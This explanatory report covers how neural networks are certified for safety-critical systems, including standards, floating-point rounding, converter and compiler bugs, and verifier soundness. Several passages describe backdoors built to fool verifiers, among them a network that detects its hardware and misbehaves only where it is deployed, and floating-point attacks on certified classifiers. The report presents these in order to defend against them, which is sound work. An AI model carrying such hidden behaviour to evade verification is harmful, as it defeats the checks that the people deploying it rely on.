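The industry standard is late. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, and a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and Christensen and colleagues, writing in August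 2026, still call the standard forthcoming.

No safety-critical neural-network product appears to have been certified for civil aircraft yet. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. The leading candidate is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne to detect other aircraft in camera images. Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the companies expected approval by early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence* reported that Daedalean was still working with EASA and the American regulator, the FAA, on certification at Level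 C.

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. The risks covered by ISO 21448 are especially important because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk may contain no fault in the usual sense. Like EASA's guidance, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the data, the development of the network and its operation, and calls for a structured safety argument instead of a single proof.

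### The bad input that nobody tested

Verification researchers object that a team can complete every step of the W and still deploy a classifier that fails on an input within its permitted conditions. Testing every pair of conditions, for example, can miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the lens is dirty. Christensen and colleagues agree that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space.

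Testing provides particularly weak evidence against very rare failures. Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A team would need about three billion test hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone. Engineers cannot test conventional software for that long either, but they can read its code and trace it to the requirements. They cannot do this with a neural network's weights, so the same development process provides less assurance for a network.

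Defenders of process evidence reply that a proof excludes bad inputs only in specified regions. For example, a proof that small pixel changes do not alter the answer does not cover snow on the runway. Defenders can also cite a review of certification research that found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of the review, formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on system design each met only some of the objectives.

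They add that a safe system does not need a perfect network. Aircraft already depend on sensors and engines that sometimes fail, and designers guard against those failures with backup components, cross-checks and procedures.

This reply is convincing for an aid such as PilotEye, because the pilot still has to look out of the window. If the network misses an aircraft, the pilot may be no worse off than without the system, as long as using it has not made the pilot less watchful. The reply is much weaker for a network that uses a camera to guide a landing. In the last seconds before touchdown there may be no time for a fallback, and a monitor that checks images statistically can miss the same unusual scene as the network.

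## Does a proof in exact arithmetic hold on real hardware?

Most proofs about an exported model apply to exact real-number arithmetic, but the device rounds numbers as it computes. Researchers who verify the program itself argue that an attacker can exploit the difference. Those who check the exported model reply that rounding errors are usually far too small to change a classifier's answer. Experiments since 2020 support each claim for different kinds of network.

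A 32-bit floating-point number, also known as single precision, has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of these numbers and rounds to 2²⁴. The calculation

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

therefore gives 0 in single precision. In double precision, which has 53 digits, it gives 1. A program that subtracts first and adds the 1 last gets 1 even in single precision.

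### Attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to invalidate verification results. They adversarially trained one image classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier.

The attack starts with a test image that MIPVerify reports as robust. It dims the image until MIPVerify only just succeeds, so that reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make the check fail. It then uses MIPVerify to find the permitted variant with the lowest margin, which is now very close to zero. It changes the pixels of that variant at random by up to 0.0000002 and keeps the changes that lower the margin PyTorch computes. If the margin becomes negative, the image is misclassified even though it lies inside the region that MIPVerify reported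 as safe.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five versions of the convolution code in PyTorch:

| Convolution code | Successful attacks, MNIST | Successful attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Ordinary processor, default | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, cuDNN library | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
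| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the successes. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the edge.

The attacker cannot change the network's weights but must know them to run MIPVerify. The attack also needs an image whose worst-case margin is almost exactly zero. CROWN's looser linear bounds gave it an accidental safety margin against this attack. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust and none of the dimmed ones.

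That protection disappears if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a small network with one score fixed at 10⁻⁷ and another computed by a ReLU. In exact arithmetic this ReLU always outputs 0, so the fixed score is always higher. In PyTorch, rounding errors could push the ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷ and change the answer, although CROWN had certified the network. A final layer can multiply both scores by 10⁷ to make them look normal, and an attacker can hide this factor by spreading it over several layers.

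*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The attacker designs the network so that the verifier's model of the arithmetic misses the trigger's effect. The verifier then reports the network as robust, but the trigger still works when the network runs. Zombori and colleagues argue that an attacker can make the gap between modelled and actual behaviour arbitrarily large, whereas the earlier attack on trained networks exploited margins close to zero.

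#### Networks that recognise the computer

In the next attack, the computer itself activates the backdoor, so the image needs no trigger. Szász (2025) summarises this study, conducted with Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*. The attack relies on a detector neuron, which computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result differs between single and double precision, and later layers use it as a switch.

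One could add such a switch to the running example:

d = ReLU(2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)

m′ = m − 1 + d

In exact arithmetic d is 1, so m′ equals m and every proof about m also applies to m′. In single precision d is 0. Since m is at most 0.5 in the square, m′ is at most −0.5, so the classifier is wrong on every input for which the proof guarantees a correct answer.

A detector for the order of operations works the same way. It can distinguish an ordinary processor from a graphics processor if the two add numbers in different orders. According to Szász, these backdoors work in practice, so a network can be safe in the environment where a team verifies it and malicious in the one where it runs.

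### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish theoretically sound verifiers, which compute bounds that always contain the network's exact output, from practically sound ones, whose bounds contain the output of the deployed program.

Some verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász illustrates why this may not be enough with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision, where whole numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart:

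| Order of additions | Computer's result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the device adds them last, the device's result is outside the verifier's interval.

Verifiers differ in how much of this problem they address. The following classification draws mainly on Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*:

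| Verifier | Rounding in the verifier's own calculation | Rounding in the network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV | Ignored | Ignored |
| PyRAT | Covered by outward rounding | Ignored |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | Avoided by exact fractions | Ignored |
| DeepZ and DeepPoly, both part of ERAN | Covered by outward rounding | Covered for standard floating-point arithmetic |
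| Software verifiers such as ESBMC | Avoided by reasoning about bits | Covered for one particular C program |

Szász reports that no existing neural-network verifier is sound for floating-point computation. Murray's classification is less strict and counts the tools in the last two rows as sound. They disagree largely about what a verifier should have to cover. Those tools model a particular kind of execution, so their results may not apply to a device that uses the Winograd method or to a lower-precision accelerator. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers specify which implementations their results cover.

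Accounting for the execution precisely also takes a lot of computation. Software verifiers left most of the properties in Manino and colleagues' benchmark undecided. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes a significant gap between verifiers' soundness in theory and their implementations.

### Are ordinary networks affected?

All these attacks involve either a specially chosen image or a specially built network. Murray tested how much rounding matters without either. He used the formally verified certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda, and its three networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

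He first confirmed that false certificates exist. For each network, a search found 30 pairs of nearby points that the network classified differently, even though the certifier had certified one point in each pair as robust at that distance. The distances ranged from 0.00000004 to 0.000002. The smallest brightness step of a pixel in an ordinary image, 1/255, is about 2,000 times the largest of these distances.

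He then took unaltered test images certified at the distances used in the original study (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141) and searched within those distances for other ordinary 8-bit images that the network classified differently. He found none for any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but a certificate can be false only if rounding errors exceed the margin by which the image passed the check, and for most images that margin was far larger than the rounding errors.

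Valot and colleagues' measurements on aircraft networks support the same conclusion. On the test samples, the outputs of the 32-bit C code differed from the trained model's by at most a millionth.

#### A small change to the weights

Murray next changed the networks so that rounding would matter. He added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and leave the Lipschitz bound unchanged. In single precision, numbers this large keep few of the digits that distinguish the classes.

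Adding 4,000,000 to both h₁ and h₂ in the running example shows the effect. The constant cancels in h₁ − h₂, but single-precision numbers of that size are 0.25 apart. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the hidden values 4,000,000.8 and 4,000,000.2 round to 4,000,000.75 and 4,000,000.25. Their difference falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the margin falls from 0.1 to 0.

The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of those Murray found another image within range that the network classified differently. With larger constants, he found 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The true counts may be higher because his search could miss cases.

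A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from the originals. This is a serious weakness if a company uses the verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier. It matters less for a team that trains its own network and knows that nobody has tampered with the weights.

#### Lower precision

When Murray ran the unaltered networks in 16-bit floating point, his search found false certificates at distances of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision.

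*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) describes quantisation errors as rare and difficult to predict, but very significant when they occur. The evidence comes from image classifiers trained on a version of Fashion MNIST with blurred class boundaries, which probably produces narrow margins more often than usual. But the finding is another reason not to judge a quantised network by its average accuracy alone.

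### The error budget

A team can replace the assumption that rounding is negligible with an inequality. Let m be the margin in exact arithmetic and m̂ the margin that the deployed program computes. If, for every input in the region,

m ≥ μ and |m̂ − m| ≤ δ, with δ < μ,

then m̂ ≥ μ − δ > 0, so the property also holds on the device. The proved margin μ is a budget for every difference between the model and the program, including rounding, the order of operations and quantisation.

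In the running example, μ is 0.1. If the device rounds both inputs to multiples of 1/255, as it would for pixel values, each input moves by at most 1/510. At the lower edge of the square, x₂ can fall from 0.3 to about 0.298, so m = 2 · 0.298 − 0.5 ≈ 0.096. The margin therefore stays at or above about 0.096, and rounding the inputs uses only 4% of the budget.

With steps of 0.25, x₂ = 0.3 rounds to 0.25 and m is exactly 0, so the required property, m > 0, fails. The same happens for every x₂ from 0.3 to just below 0.375, which is more than a third of the square. The two scores are then equal, and the classifier's answer depends on how the program breaks ties.

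To use this argument, the team has to use the verifier to check whether any permitted input gives a margin below μ, because a positive margin is not enough. The verifier's rounding must not make μ too large, and δ must hold for the whole region, not only for test inputs.

Jia and Rinard warn against an informal version of this idea, which is to verify a network for pixel changes of 0.1 and claim robustness only for 0.09999. They point out that this guarantees nothing, because the error can be much larger in some networks and the verifier itself may be wrong. The detector in the running example changes the margin by 1, ten times the budget. Jia and Rinard's objection rules out a guessed safety margin, but not a proved value of δ.

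### Proving a limit on the rounding error

Murray shows how to compute such a limit. When a computer adds n products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|p₁| + … + |pₙ|),

apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here p₁ to pₙ are the exact products and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The limit holds for every order of the additions, so it also covers the change of order in Szász's example.

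For a layer with 784 inputs, the first factor is about 0.00005. In 16-bit floating point, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 0.47, so the possible error is almost half the sum of the products' sizes. For the detector neuron, whose three terms have a total size of about 33 million, the formula gives a possible error of about 6, far above the running example's budget of 0.1.

Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds a new error of its own. Murray follows both effects through the network and obtains two limits on the error in the margin. E₁ applies at the image itself and E₂ anywhere within distance ε of it. The certifier accepts the image if, for every rival class,

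m̂ > εL + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the Lipschitz bound. At the centre of the square in the running example, m̂ is about 0.3 and L is 2. The corners are 0.141 away, so εL is about 0.283 and about 0.017 remains for rounding. The actual rounding error is less than a millionth.

The program also checks that no intermediate result can overflow. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

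#### What the limit costs

The check is stricter than before, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray compared three versions in single precision. HIGGS is a set of particle physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified with worst-case rounding | Certified with measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
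| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

For the last column, the program also runs each input in double precision and measures how far the single-precision values deviate from the double-precision ones. It adds the small proven error bound of the double-precision run, so the result is still a guarantee. This takes extra time, but a team can do it before deployment.

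Allowing for worst-case rounding removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values, which makes the rounding limit larger, and the distance ε is smaller. Network size does not explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points. Murray had found no false certificate among these test images at the standard distance, so most of the lost certificates were probably correct and were removed because it is hard to prove that the rounding error is small.

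The check takes at most 17 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and it rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It is crude but safe, and certified nothing at the standard distances for the networks with the large added constants.

The GPU version of ERAN, the other available tool Murray could run on networks of this size, did much worse. For CIFAR-10, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.3% in exact arithmetic to 3.0% in single precision, even with a setting that underestimated the rounding error. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication, and these allowances accumulate through the layers.

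Murray ran the networks with his own code instead of TensorFlow's, because TensorFlow's single-precision code replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the proved theory doesn't allow. He extended the theory to cover this but didn't extend the Rocq proof. His method also covers only simple layered networks and excludes fused operations, which combine several steps before rounding. In 16-bit floating point, neither his method nor ERAN certified anything.

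### Fixing the order of operations

A simpler remedy is to make the device add numbers in a specified order. Generated C code does this if the compiler preserves the order. If the verifier uses the same order and rounds its limits outward, the mismatch in Szász's example disappears. The device also gives the same result each time, which makes failures easier to reproduce.

The program still rounds when it adds numbers in a fixed order, so the verifier has to account for rounding error. Fixing the order also rules out many fast kernels, because graphics processors gain speed by adding many groups of numbers at once. A limit on rounding error that holds for any order avoids this restriction but is usually looser. A fixed order therefore suits a small network on an embedded processor better than a large image classifier.

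### Fixed-point code with a proved error

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as an integer and treats a fixed number of its binary digits as the fractional part. Adding numbers in the same format is exact unless the result overflows, so the order of additions doesn't matter. Mistry, Saha and Biswas use this kind of regularity to model integer-only networks bit by bit in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*.

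Jia and Rinard suggest a related way to remove rounding errors. If every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the implementation's error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. For example, if all exact results are multiples of 0.01 and the program computes 0.6403, the exact value must be 0.64. This requires a network with coarse weights and values, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

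Another option is to accept some rounding error and choose a number format that keeps it within a set limit. The tool Daisy computes a guaranteed bound on the rounding error of fixed-point code and looks for the shortest number formats that meet a given error target. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) combines Daisy with proofs about controllers.

### Control rules that tolerate errors

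A controller must keep the car or aircraft safe even if a rounding error changes the network's output. Teuber and colleagues therefore start from control rules already proved safe for a model of the physical system, then prove that the network follows those rules even when the sensors, computation and actuators have small errors.

Some rules are safe in exact arithmetic but cannot keep a real robot safe. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v towards the wall once per second, and stays safe if v ≤ p. If the robot can only move forwards, it must choose v = 0 when it reaches the wall, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays the problem, because small errors can still move the robot forwards a little at a time.

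Allowing the robot to reverse solves this. Teuber and colleagues use the controller

v = 9.5 − 1 / (0.01(p + 10)).

At the wall, where p = 0, the controller gives a speed of v = −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the distance sensor reads 0.25 too high, the controller computes about −0.256 instead. If the computation or the motor then adds another 0.25, the speed is about −0.006, and the robot still doesn't move towards the wall. The safety proof covers all distances from 0 to 100, with errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor reading and the speed.

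A 32-bit fixed-point version had a worst-case rounding error of 0.00000537. The allowed error was 0.25, so Daisy could shorten the numbers to at most 17 bits, which reduced the computing time from 68 to 30 processor cycles.

They also tested neural networks for cruise control and for VCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system. One cruise-control network outputs an acceleration, and the other chooses among braking, holding speed and accelerating. The two VCAS networks are used after the advice "do not climb" or "do not descend".

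| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Fixed-point length needed | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 32 bits | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1 minute | 1 minute | 32 bits | 579 |
| VCAS, do not climb | 19 minutes | 27 minutes | 42 bits | 655 |
| VCAS, do not descend | 16 minutes | 19 minutes | 42 bits | 656 |

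The original rules for continuous cruise control tolerated no error because they relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rules and proved them safe before checking the network again. Without analyzing the rules' tolerance for error, they could easily have mistaken this flaw for one in the network.

In a classifier such as the three-action network, any error near the boundary between two classes can change the answer, and no finite precision can prevent that. The proof therefore requires every answer that an error could produce at that point to be safe, rather than requiring the answer to stay the same. For example, if braking and holding speed are both safe at a certain distance, the device can output either one.

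This is the best solution to the rounding problem for small controllers, because it uses the same budget for sensors, arithmetic and motors. It is harder to apply to an image classifier, which usually has no comparable physical model showing which wrong answers are harmless. The networks were also small. The cruise-control networks have about 12,000 parameters, and generating the fixed-point code took one and a half to two hours per network. Shorter numbers gave total reductions of only 2% to 6% compared with a single fixed length, much less than in the robot example.

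### Hardware that computes exactly

In July 2026 Kushner and colleagues proposed changing the hardware to match the proof. Their method, lazy arithmetic, computes the most significant part of a number first and adds further parts only when a later step needs them, so the calculation can be as precise as necessary without using many digits everywhere.

ReLUs suit this method because computing their output often requires only the sign of the input. Suppose a device is computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ starts with 0.3 and x₂ with 0.5. Those digits are enough to show that the difference is negative, so the device can output 0 without using the rest.

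Kushner and colleagues counted how many 8-bit parts an example network needed for each of 8.92 million comparisons. In the convolution layers with ReLUs, one part was enough for 99.6% of comparisons and two were enough for the rest. In the max-pooling layers, 18.3% needed more than one part, and the longest needed 1,151. The longest comparisons were between exactly equal numbers, because leading digits can show that two numbers differ but not that they are equal. A practical device would need a separate way to handle ties.

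The proposed hardware is a systolic array, a grid of simple processing units that pass partial results to their neighbours. It would keep three copies of the most significant parts, so that a bit flipped by radiation or an attacker would not change the answer.

If the approach by Kushner and colleagues works, a proof in exact arithmetic would apply to the device without an allowance for rounding. But they describe it as work in progress. The software is complete but runs with significant overhead, and they were still developing the hardware. They do not report speed or energy measurements for a complete device, so a team choosing hardware now would still need an error budget.

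## Can the conversion tools, compilers and verifiers be trusted?

An error budget for rounding is valid only if the device runs the right network. If a converter drops a layer or a compiler generates wrong code, the output can change by any amount, and a faulty verifier can approve a network that violates the property being checked. Many engineers accept these risks because other users find most of the bugs in popular tools and a team can test what the tools produce. Researchers who want the tools proved correct reply that the most dangerous faults produce no error message.

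### How often converters fail

*Interoperability in Deep Learning*, a study led from Purdue University, classified 200 problems that users had reported and developers had fixed, half in tf2onnx and half in PyTorch's ONNX converter. In 56% of cases the converter crashed, and in 33% it wrote a valid file that computed something different from the original network. The study cites a similar pattern in deep-learning compilers, where 359 failures in the code that loads models included 63% crashes and 28% wrong models.

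These figures are shares of reported problems, so they do not measure how often conversions fail. Users probably report fewer silent errors than crashes, because silent errors are harder to notice.

To estimate failure rates, the Purdue team converted 1,761 networks from Hugging Face, a public collection of models, each of which existed in a TensorFlow and a PyTorch version. They also generated random networks from operations that ONNX supports. They then ran the converted networks in ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and compared the outputs with those of the originals:

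| Result | TensorFlow, real | TensorFlow, generated | PyTorch, real | PyTorch, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own export code failed | 456 | – | 342 | – |
| Converter failed | 65 | 800 | 20 | 2 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 19 | 757 | 27 | 741 |
| Outputs differed | 9 | 220 | 11 | 100 |
| Outputs matched | 1,212 | 43 | 1,361 | 881 |

Of the TensorFlow networks that ran, 0.7% of the real ones and 84% of the generated ones (220 of 263) gave different outputs. The study reports 12% for the generated networks because its total includes those that never ran.

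However, many of these differences may be harmless. The team counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a failure. Adjacent single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a difference in the last digit could fail the test. The C code that Valot and colleagues accepted for aircraft networks deviated by up to 7 × 10⁻⁷ and would also have failed. But the team tried only 100 random inputs for each generated network, so it could have missed larger errors on other inputs.

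Unusual combinations of operations seem to matter more in conversion errors than individual operations. Of the 320 generated networks whose outputs differed after conversion, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in a correctly converted network. The converters' test suites contain very few of the sequences that the differing networks shared. A safety team can reduce its risk by using common layers in a common order, but conversion may still fail. Among versions of T5, a language model, tf2onnx converted 183 correctly and failed on 56 others with the same architecture, and the researchers could not find out why.

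The 0.7% may not apply to the device's .tflite file, which comes from a different converter.

### A compiler fault in production

Google developed the XLA compiler for TensorFlow, and JAX also uses it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a fault in XLA's version for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, affected the language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

A language model picks its next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities, much as a classifier picks a class from a list of scores. Anthropic used a fast, approximate operation to find the most probable tokens. It was meant to be inaccurate only for improbable tokens, but on TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools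 were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

An earlier workaround had hidden the fault in the approximate operation. Anthropic's program computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but XLA could carry out some steps in 32 bits to save time. For example, the most probable token might have a probability of 0.501 in 32 bits, which rounds to 0.5 in the 16-bit format. If one step computed the highest probability as 0.501 and the next kept only tokens whose 16-bit value was at least that high, the program would discard that token. Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added the workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault.

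Anthropic deployed the change on 25 August and began reversing it on 4 September. Its evaluations had not detected the drop in quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company then switched to an exact operation, which was no longer much slower.

A classifier could have the same kind of fault. A proof that the correct class has the highest score is useless if the compiled code picks a different class. A test on a developer's computer would not have found this fault either, which is a strong reason to test the compiled program on the target hardware, with the batch size it will use in service.

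### Training the same network again

For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times on CIFAR-100 with TensorFlow 1.14, using the same libraries and the same model of graphics processor each time. They also fixed the random seeds, so every run had the same initial weights, order of examples and dropout. The accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Cordeiro and colleagues cite this 2.9% difference but attribute it to different platforms, although the platform was the same in every run.

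Parallel threads on a graphics processor can add numbers in a different order in each run. The first time TensorFlow needs an operation such as convolution, it also times several methods and keeps the fastest, so two runs may use different methods. The differences are tiny at first, but training magnifies them. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that changing a single bit of the initial weights led to vastly different trained networks.

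The average accuracy hides larger changes in individual classes. In the 16 runs by Pham and colleagues, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. This was the most extreme case, and the percentages are consistent with 8 and 19 correct answers out of only 21 pictures. But a similar change in the class "pedestrian" would matter a great deal, and an engineer who looked only at the average would miss it. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that the software alone could cause such differences.

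#### What deterministic mode fixes

TensorFlow can avoid much of this variation. In version 1.14, setting the environment variable `TF_CUDNN_DETERMINISTIC` to 1 excluded the nondeterministic methods in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. Later versions have a broader setting, `enable_op_determinism`, which makes an operation return exactly the same result for the same inputs on the same hardware and software. If TensorFlow has no deterministic kernel for an operation, the operation stops with an error. The user still has to fix the random seeds, and training usually becomes slower.

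Deterministic mode makes a run repeatable only in the same environment. A new graphics processor or library version may add numbers in a different order, and a difference in the last digit can change the trained weights. The setting does not correct a faulty kernel, which will produce the same error each time. It also has no effect on the exported model. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Keras and PyTorch let users fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime does not.

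This matters when engineers want to reproduce a failure, or when a regulator such as EASA expects repeatable training, but it does not invalidate a proof about saved weights.

### Moving a trained network to another phone

Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a 6% difference in accuracy across whole image-recognition pipelines. The figure comes from *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, by Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020). They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room, had each phone photograph the same pictures, and classified the photographs with the same network, keeping its weights fixed. The accuracies in the preprint range from 59% to 64%, a difference closer to five percentage points than six.

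The phones disagreed more often than these averages suggest. For 14–17% of the pictures, the network was right with at least one phone's photograph and wrong with another's. To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time:

| What differed | Pictures with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression quality | 7.6% |
| File format | 9.7% |
| Software that converts raw sensor data into an image | 14.1% |
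| Phone's processor and operating system, with JPEG files | 0.64% |
| Phone's processor and operating system, with PNG files | 0% |

The last two rows come from running the network on five phones with identical image files. Two phones decoded the JPEG files differently from the other three, which explains the 0.64%. With PNG files, no answer changed.

In this experiment, differences in arithmetic between phones were harmless, but the software that prepared the images caused many errors. That software is usually not part of the exported model, so a verifier does not check it. The study covers only a few phones and one network, but it suggests that a team should take as much care to keep the camera settings and image decoder unchanged as it does with the weights.

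### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers have bugs too. A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because verifiers often report only "unsat", with no proof to check.

In VNN-COMP, organisers can recognise a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property. Kaulen and colleagues count 437 answers from one 2025 entrant, SobolBox, that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. But if no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers cannot distinguish a false proof from a correct one, so α,β-CROWN's error-free record is only moderately strong evidence that its proofs are correct.

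*SoundnessBench* (2024) tries to solve this problem with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. Its developers trained each network to be wrong at the planted points and both correct and robust at most others. Many verifiers begin with a gradient search, which tends to miss an isolated failure among inputs with wide margins. The verifier then has to attempt a proof, and a verifier that reports success must contain a bug.

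The α,β-CROWN team contributed a version of the benchmark to the competition. The description published in 2025 said that every instance had a counterexample, so a developer could have stopped a tool from answering "unsat" on this benchmark without fixing any bug. Ladner and colleagues omit that statement from the 2026 description and add a residual network, in which layers can pass values directly to later ones. But the benchmark's networks still use only a few common operations, so a verifier can pass the test and still have a bug in how it handles max-pooling, for example.

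### Proof certificates

With a proof certificate, users no longer have to trust the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues describe proofs of "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, and Marabou already produces them.

The running example on the wider region, with x₁ in [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5], shows what such a certificate contains. The verifier looks for an input with m ≤ 0 and splits the problem at the ReLU that computes h₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then m = 2x₂ − 0.5, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

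0.5 − 2x₂ ≥ 0

x₂ − 0.3 ≥ 0.

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives −0.1 ≥ 0, which is false, so this branch contains no counterexample. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the conditions are

0.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0

x₁ − 0.3 ≥ 0

x₂ − 0.3 ≥ 0.

Their sum is again −0.1 ≥ 0.

The certificate records the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and 2 in the first branch and 1, 1 and 1 in the second. The checker confirms that the branches cover both states of the ReLU and that no multiplier of an inequality is negative. It then multiplies the inequalities by their multipliers, adds them, and checks that all variables cancel and the remaining statement is false. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose the split or found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a branch has no solution.

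#### The cost of checking

Each branch needs its own multipliers. If a search ends in 100,000 branches with 1,000 inequalities each, the certificate may contain 100 million multipliers.

Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so its sums contain rounding errors. This hardly matters when the contradiction is −0.1 ≥ 0, but it could matter if the left side were −10⁻¹⁵. Researchers therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a language designed for proofs about programs. This checker calculates with exact numbers, which Cordeiro and colleagues report limits its speed. One reason is that exact fractions need more digits as a program adds them. For example, 1/3 + 1/7 is 10/21, and long sums can produce numbers with hundreds of digits.

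Users also have to choose between certificates and performance. Cordeiro and colleagues list proof certificates as a feature of Marabou but not of α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner. For a small sensor network that both tools can handle, it makes sense to search with α,β-CROWN and then produce the final proof with Marabou. For a large image classifier, a team may have to accept a result without a certificate.

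### Checking the conversion

A certificate covers the exported model as the verifier read it. The team still needs evidence that the device's program computes the same function.

#### Comparing outputs

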